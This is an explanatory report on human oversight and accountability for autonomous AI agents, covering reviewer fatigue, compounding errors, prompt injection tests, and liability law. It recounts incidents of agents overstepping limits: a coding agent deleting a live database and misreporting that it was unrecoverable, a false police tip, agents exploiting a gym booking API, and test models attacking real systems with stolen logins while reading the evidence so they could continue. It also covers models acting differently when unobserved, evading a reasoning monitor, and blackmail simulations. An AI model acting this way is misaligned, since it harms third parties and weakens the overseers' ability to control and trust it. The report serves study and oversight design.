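| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what would change her mind |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together; software checks whatever requires no judgement |
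| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and plants known errors to see if reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and don't have to meet output targets |

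Some of these measures have obvious drawbacks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance. People also seem to dislike software that stops them relying on it too much. A small company may not have a second expert to take over when the first gets tired.

Planting errors is one of the more promising ideas because it measures whether oversight works. Airport security already does this by inserting fake threats into luggage X-rays, and Anthropic's experiment did much the same on a large scale. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because the operator would stop trusting it, but a little less trust might be an improvement for a reviewer who approves almost everything.

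Bainbridge mainly suggested that operators practice, either by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, by using a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators. A software company could follow this advice by having its developers fix some bugs without an agent, although this would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

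Auto mode resembles the remedies under decision design because it leaves routine checks to software and saves the user's attention for the remaining cases. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want automatic checks to supplement a reviewer, while auto mode removes the reviewer from most decisions, so it could bring back the problem of taking over. When Claude Code returns to manual approvals after a series of blocks, the agent is probably doing something unusual, and the user may not have looked at its work for an hour.

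#### Three objections

Some critics think agents' effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as people get used to them, as happened with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their distinction between search engines and agents is persuasive, but they also rely on people's own reports of losing focus, which are weaker evidence because users who have adapted well are less likely to write about their experience.

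A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools of this kind. But an explanation helps only if the user thinks about it, and they expect users' ability to do that to decline. An explanation can also be wrong, or lead the user to trust the agent too much. A better interface also won't help someone who has been approving actions all day and needs a break.

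The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that human oversight will be unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They don't expect any agent to be perfect, partly because different users need conflicting things from it. They also argue that training on human preferences won't remove the need for oversight, because people often prefer fluent, confident answers that discourage them from checking.

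This is a good reason to keep some oversight of agents, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each action. Someone who expects agents to keep making mistakes can still prefer an automated check to a tired reviewer.

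## Do agents left to work alone do what people intended?

If people approve most of the dangerous commands an agent proposes, safety depends largely on how often and why agents propose them. An agent working alone can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to book her a hotel room for a conference, at no more than $200 a night.

- **Plain error:** The agent books the wrong week, although she gave the dates clearly.
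- **Incomplete goal:** The agent books a cheap room an hour's drive from the conference, because she never mentioned distance.
- **Takeover by an outsider:** A hotel's web page contains hidden text telling AI agents to send the guest's card details to another address, and the agent does so.
- **Working around a restriction:** Every room nearby costs $260, and her company's booking system rejects anything above $200. The agent enters part of the price as "conference fees", and the booking goes through.

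Different kinds of human input are likely to catch each of these.

| Failure | Most useful human input | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Reviewing the result | She may miss the error, or find it too late to undo |
| Incomplete goal | Answering a question, or reading the plan | The agent has to notice the gap, or the plan has to reveal it |
| Takeover | Approving payments and messages to outsiders | An attacker can make the request look routine |
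| Workaround | Approving or watching each step | She has to recognise the step as a workaround |

A final review is least likely to catch the workaround, because the manager gets what she wanted, a room near the conference at a price the system accepted. Approving every step could in principle catch all four failures. But Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and a command that causes one of these failures may look harmless.

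### How errors add up over a long task

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Steps in the job | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
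| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If errors become ten times rarer, as when accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9%, an agent can do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This may partly explain why time horizons have grown so fast.

Real agents differ from this model because they notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

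Errors also tend to come in groups, as when an agent misreads a file and builds on the mistake. If a 100-step job contains one error on average, but errors come in groups of ten, only about one job in ten has any errors. More jobs succeed than if errors occurred independently, but the failed ones contain more errors.

An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error and can still undo it. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes without human approval, and the project was under a freeze meant to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

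When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. The remark about panic is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Lemkin had instructed the model to get human approval, but the software evidently let the agent act without it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data and starting work on a planning-only mode. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had made the same mistake.

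Anthropic described two near-misses from its own staff's use of Claude that also look like plain errors. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In the other, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's check stopped both before they did harm. Anthropic doesn't say what the user wanted in the second case, so an incomplete instruction may have contributed.

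### Why instructions are always incomplete

Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that Chan and colleagues drew on, explains why delegation can go wrong even when nobody makes a mistake. An employer, for example, may not know how costly the work is or be able to see what a worker does. Ideally, the two would sign a complete contract specifying the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation.

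No one can write such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the main reasons. People can't foresee everything, and it takes time and money to work out and write down what they do foresee. A court may not be able to verify some of the facts that matter. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties presumably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

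Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers face the same problem when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race. The two researchers think such gaps between what developers reward and what they intend are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

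A human worker starts out with her own interests, while a developer chooses what an AI system is rewarded for. The developer and the system could in principle share a goal, but in practice the stated reward differs from what the developer wants, which creates a conflict between them.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people look outside the contract to fill them. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in its path. If breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward, the robot will knock it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so her contract has an implied term against breaking it.

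A general rule such as "change as little as possible" can't replace this knowledge. The worker should probably break the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to consult a community's norms and institutions, as people do, instead of relying on a fixed list of values.

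Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. The robot had no information about vases, but a model trained on a large amount of human writing can explain why people value them. It may still not act on that knowledge. In a test of business decisions, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 rationalised price fixing, which the model had previously described as unethical.

#### The false tip to the police

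In an automated test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer.

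Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A human worker would be very unlikely to take this as permission to send the police invented evidence.

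The harm was small. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. But the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A person approving each submission would probably have stopped this one, since the problem is obvious to anyone who reads the form. A rule against submitting forms might also have worked, though adding such a rule may not be enough. Fortune describes another incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

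Asking a person to decide has limits too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic model by Aghion and Tirole that separates formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (the ability to decide in practice). A user who has to approve a command she doesn't understand has formal authority, but the agent has much of the real authority.

### Instructions from outsiders

An agent reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and the harness puts this text into the same prompt as the user's request. An attacker can plant instructions in the text for the model to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions even if the user's request was perfect and the agent makes no other errors.

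Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test this on coding agents in July 2026. The testers tried 72 attacks ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude models running in auto mode, and 0.09% worked on average when those models ran without auto mode's checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% without it.

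Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. The test used a fixed set of attacks prepared against an older Claude model. A real attacker can study an agent and keep revising the attack, so even a very low success rate in such a test doesn't mean the agent is safe.

A permission prompt can help here if it shows enough detail. The office manager knows that booking a hotel doesn't involve sending her card number to a stranger. But the prompt may show only an unfamiliar web address, and she can't tell from that whether it belongs to a stranger or to the hotel's payment company.

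### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of cases, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required payment or an access code, and got around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic attributes most of these to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. It considered the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

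In another, similar near-miss at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. If Claude had succeeded, the user would have received a working link to her report and might not have noticed that anyone else could read it.

This also happens outside AI companies. Scott reports in *Claude agent hacked a gym's booking API* that an Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class. The agent broke into the booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move the man up the waiting list.

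The security firm Aikido then re-created the incident with a simulated gym, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes. In nine of ten runs, the agent bypassed a limit on when customers could book, and in two of those it also cancelled another simulated customer's reservation. The behaviour was therefore repeatable in that setting, though few booking systems may be so easy to exploit.

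#### Hacking tests that reached real targets

The most serious cases come from tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in such a test had found an unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to get onto the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agent spent five days breaking into outside computers to get into Hugging Face, apparently in search of the test's answers.

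Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same month. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

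| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's; downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
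| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Decided the internet was a replica, then stopped when it found otherwise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* sums up the cause: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

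To test those beliefs, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same output without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had recklessly pursued the task.

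A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The misconfigured connection and the incomplete instructions still mattered, since nobody had told any of the models which systems they could attack. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic gave it clues that it had no authorisation.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

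Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest one reason agents might behave this way. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, it is easier for developers to measure whether an agent finished a task than whether it showed good judgement about when to stop. However, Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on.

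Newer models do better, but not well enough to remove the concern. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently with a real target.

### How often serious failures happen

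News reports usually leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents. Even with a total, the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The UK institute's 9 cases in 43 runs amount to 21%. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 runs out of roughly 141,000 in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. Many of those 141,000 probably had no working connection, whereas the institute deliberately provided one. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often a programmer's coding agent will misbehave.

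Ordinary use is much less dangerous than a hacking test. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's replies. But an agent may produce 100 replies in a single job. If each reply independently carried a 0.01% risk, about 1% of such jobs would include an attempt.

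Rare accidents can still account for most of the damage. Suppose that 10,000 jobs produce 500 small mistakes that take 10 minutes each to fix, and one deleted database that takes 10,000 minutes to fix. The small mistakes take 5,000 minutes in total, half as long as the deletion. Someone who watched a random 1,000 of those jobs would see about 50 small mistakes but would have a 90% chance of missing the deletion, and if she missed it, the agents would look safer to her than they are.

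Serious failures can also stay hidden for months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The company found it in August, while collecting records for METR, which has since agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic partly because it has searched and published so much, so counting known incidents is a poor way to compare its models with other companies' models.

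### Losing control or lacking reliability

Bengio and colleagues worry about agents that gain power and resist correction to protect their own goals. The four Anthropic incidents mostly don't fit this description. According to Anthropic, the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't try to hide their actions. Some tried to abandon the task.

The Mythos 5 incident supports one step in the theoretical argument, that money and access are useful for almost any goal. The model had only an exercise to complete, but it looked for money, opened accounts and used other people's logins because these could help it finish. An agent can therefore seek power that nobody gave it even if it has no long-term goals.

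The Mythos 5 case also raised doubts about whether people would notice a worse one. The model admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the incident because that reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. Auto mode's check would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

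The clearest examples of models acting on motives of their own come from simulations. Anthropic describes models that disobeyed a user in order to protect another model or to influence a human colleague. In its earlier simulations, models took harmful actions in scenarios about blackmail and corporate espionage, though the company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. These simulations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

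So the incidents partly support the fear of losing control, but they are stronger evidence of a need for reliability. Ordinary engineering would have prevented much of the harm. Replit could separate its databases, and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Workarounds are harder to guard against than random errors, however, because a persistent agent keeps trying until something works. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, the chance that it stops 100 independent attempts in a row is only 37%. Small chances of failure add up over repeated attempts just as they do over the steps of a long task.

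## Who is accountable for what an agent does?

Someone has to bear the loss when an agent does something nobody wanted. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of ordering the supplies locally, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

The white paper names four parties that could have prevented this. Each of them can also blame somebody else.

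| Party | What it could have done | What it might say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a more reliable model | The deployer let the model spend money without asking |
| Deployer | Stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval | The model made the mistake, and the user let it use her card |
| User | Kept an agent with known faults away from her money | The deployer sold the agent for errands like this one |
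| Airline | Required a person to confirm the purchase | The booking looked like any other |

Shavit and colleagues think accountability should mainly give people a reason to prevent harm as efficiently as possible. That usually means holding accountable whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose one order in 10,000 goes wrong like this and costs $1,500, an average of 15 cents per order. The deployer could make the agent ask before spending more than $200. If one order in 100 triggers the question, and answering takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time, the question costs a quarter of a cent per order. Even if users stopped only one bad purchase in seven, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, it would save about 2 cents per order. The deployer should therefore add the question, and having to pay for unwanted tickets would give it a reason to.

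Who should be held accountable can depend on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that if a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, more responsibility may fall on the doctor using it. If a company markets a similar agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company.

### The responsibility gap

It can make sense to make a company pay for harm even if nobody there deserves blame. The idea that nobody might be to blame goes back to 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

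He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A person has control if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who has control, even if they are unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

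A machine that learns doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The error also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

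He thinks that putting a person in charge of checking the machine doesn't solve the problem. Sometimes the machine works too fast for the person to check, or has information the person lacks. And if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machines. This is an early version of the dispute over minimal human input.

An agent's model usually doesn't learn during a job, but the argument still applies because nobody can list in advance everything the model might do. For example, the developer didn't foresee the ticket to Japan, and the user didn't choose it.

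However, people can be responsible for an earlier decision. Even if the deployer couldn't predict this particular ticket, it could easily predict that an agent with access to a bank card would sometimes buy the wrong thing. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for failing to warn buyers about such dangers, but he dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that any particular action will be free of error. That seems too strict, since a haulage company that skips brake checks is at fault even if it can't predict which of its lorries will crash.

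A gap in accountability does remain when everyone took reasonable precautions and something still went wrong. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a Mars rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the cost through taxes or insurance. That is satisfactory when the loss is a rover, but less so when an agent has lost a stranger's savings.

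### Blaming the person who clicked "approve"

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite danger, that the blame falls on a person who had little real control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the driver. The paper opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The person who faced possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

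Her fullest example is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let the cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had far less control over the reactor than the headlines suggested. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the instrument they relied on instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that night.

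If the cheesecake agent asks for permission before it buys the ticket and the user clicks "approve", her responsibility should depend on what she saw. If the prompt read "Buy a non-refundable ticket to Tokyo for $1,500?", she had the relevant facts and could have refused, so she meets Matthias's conditions for control. It seems fair to hold her at least partly responsible, even if she clicked without reading. But if the prompt read "Run checkout.py?" and was the fifteenth that evening, she could have refused but didn't have the facts she needed to decide. Blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone, though it would be tempting because her click was the only human decision close to the purchase.

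A clear prompt doesn't necessarily absolve the deployer, either. One user who overlooks an obvious warning may just be careless, but if most users overlook it, as most of Anthropic's testers did, the deployer can predict this and shares responsibility for relying on them to notice it.

Shavit and colleagues note that a human in the loop can be a way to assign liability as well as to make a system more reliable. These purposes can conflict. If clicking to approve an action made the user fully liable, a deployer could protect itself by adding prompts, even useless ones. It would have a reason to show the user facts such as the price and destination if it remained liable whenever the user lacked them.

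### Making sure that someone answers

Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity could be a person, a company or another legal entity, but not an AI system alone. They hope society will agree on basic precautions for developers, deployers and users, so that after an accident people can identify who failed to take one.

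An agent may cause harm even when everyone responsible for it took proper precautions. One solution is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Victims then get compensation without anyone having to claim that the company was at fault.

Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible however agentic a system is. They compare those people to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison is a good reply to Matthias, because an employer can be at fault for hiring a reckless driver without foreseeing the particular crash. But it doesn't establish who the employer is when there are several candidates, as in the cheesecake example, where both the deployer and the user chose to use the model.

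Chan and colleagues also want to look beyond individuals. A developer who releases a harmful system probably deserves some blame, but economic incentives and company culture may have pushed her to release it. Even if she were punished, her successor would face the same pressures.

#### Insurance and legal personhood

Some scholars have proposed making agents legal persons, as companies are, and requiring them to carry insurance. Shavit and colleagues mention this as a more radical way to achieve accountability. The cheesecake buyer could then claim against the agent, and its insurer would pay. If the policy paid regardless of fault, she wouldn't have to prove which of the other parties had made the mistake. The insurer could also charge less for agents that ask before making large purchases, which would preserve the incentive to be careful.

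This proposal depends mostly on the insurance. If an agent were a legal person without insurance, it would have no money to pay its victims, and its owner could use its legal status to avoid liability. Governments could instead require deployers to insure their agents, much as they require drivers to insure their cars, without changing the agents' legal status.

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but agents built on the same model may fail together. Shavit and colleagues call these correlated failures. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $1 million, and can cover them with a premium of $100 per agent. If they instead share a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making them all fail, the average cost is still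 $1 million a year. But in the year they fail, the insurer owes $1 billion, which it can't pay from premiums of $100 per agent.

#### Logs and identifiers

Someone has to establish what happened, whoever is liable. In the cheesecake case, the record of actions that Shavit and colleagues recommend would show how the agent went from looking for ingredients to buying a plane ticket, what it displayed before the purchase and whether the user approved. This would help determine whether any approval was informed. The agent's explanation afterwards would be a poor substitute. Because the deployer usually holds the record and may also be the defendant, it would be safer for someone else to keep a copy.

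A record is of little use to an outsider who doesn't know whose agent harmed him. He could find out from the identifiers that Shavit and colleagues propose. These would be optional in many situations to protect privacy, but a bank or an airline could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. Identifiers would not help the victim of a hacker who used an agent to develop the attack, because the victim would never have had a chance to ask for an identifier.

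### Whom people blame

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so ordinary people's judgments of such cases matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a fictional story in which one party, usually an AI system, hacked bank accounts and caused financial losses. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

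In the first experiment, 50 people read about an AI system that decided by itself to hack the accounts after a user told it to make money. On average, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided.

| Who decided what | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
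| The user chose to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the method. Their blame did not change significantly when the AI had also chosen the goal, even though the AI in that version was seeking power for itself.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI told the person to hack the accounts, the person's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 57. When the AI only told the person to make money, the figures were 94 and 26. Participants judged a human who followed a criminal instruction much more harshly than an AI that did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse.

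The fourth experiment added the developer, who had either ignored tests showing that the system could attack banks or never run them. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions, with average ratings of about 78 and 82. Compared with the second experiment, the user's ratings fell, while the AI's barely changed. Carro and Lagnado point out that people still tend to hold developers responsible even when the AI plays the leading part. This is good evidence that people will find a human to blame, but it doesn't refute Matthias, who claimed that such blame might be unfair.

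The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, her blame fell from 50 to 28, although she did the same thing. If this effect is real, a lawyer might change a jury's view of a user just by describing the software in more detail. But Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the later group was about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

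None of the stories included a user who approved an action the AI had proposed. The second experiment suggests that such a user's share of the blame would depend on whether people thought she had chosen the method by clicking "approve". If they did, they might judge her almost as harshly as the user who asked for the hacking. These were also quick judgements about fictional events, and a jury that hears days of evidence may judge differently.

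### What the law requires

Few laws mention agents specifically, but Osmond and Jego note that existing laws generally cover them under broader categories, such as AI systems. The table shows the status of four sets of rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | When they apply | Do they require human input? | Do they make anyone compensate victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's human oversight duty | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, but authorities can fine companies |
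| EU Product Liability Directive | From 9 December 2026 | No | Yes, mainly manufacturers |
| California's AB 316 | Since January 2026 | No | Not by itself, but it removes one defence |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Since January 2026, voluntarily | It recommends approval of significant actions | No |

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. They generally don't have to approve each action, but for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

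The National Law Review explains that high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that shops for cheesecake ingredients would not.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most such uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The regulation lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in a set of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the list doesn't define it.

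The Act assigns duties to a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it. Osmond and Jego object that this division doesn't work when a company takes a freely available model, puts it in an agent loop and connects it to a live database. They find no clear rule about who is accountable for what the combination does. Article 25 partly resolves this by giving the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, but it doesn't cover agents outside the high-risk categories.

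The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company could therefore sell an agent that never asks for approval, as long as the agent is safe enough without that check.

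The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim didn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the cheesecake buyer couldn't use it to recover the price of her ticket. She would need another basis for her claim, such as breach of contract, and so would a company whose agent deleted its customer database.

#### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether others were at fault.

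If the cheesecake buyer sued the deployer in California, the deployer couldn't argue that the agent had bought the ticket on its own. But it could argue that the user was partly at fault, so the four parties could keep blaming one another. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a purchase, which is close to Matthias's argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, warned that courts may struggle with such cases because traditional liability relies on foreseeability and blame. Much will depend on how specific the foresight has to be. The deployer could easily have foreseen that its agent would sometimes buy the wrong thing, but not that it would buy a ticket to Japan.

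EPIC, an American privacy organisation, also describes SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't compensate anyone, but the reports may help the authorities learn about harms they would otherwise have missed.

#### Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and what data it can access, and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve significant actions. Of the four sets of rules, this comes closest to calling for human approval of an ordinary agent's actions, but it is voluntary.

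### Can liability replace supervision?

A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes can choose how to prevent them. The cheesecake agent's deployer might set a spending cap, switch to a better model or arrange refunds with airlines, none of which needs a person to approve each purchase. If approval prompts caught few errors, the deployer would have a reason to find something better, while a company that only had to comply with a rule requiring approvals might keep them. For small, frequent and easily traced losses, liability could probably replace much of the supervision that users now provide.

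Liability works less well when the harm is irreversible. The threat of a large payment can still make a company careful, but the payment can't bring back a life or make leaked medical records private again. A company may also accept a small risk of having to pay for a death, even though the person who might die would never have agreed to that risk.

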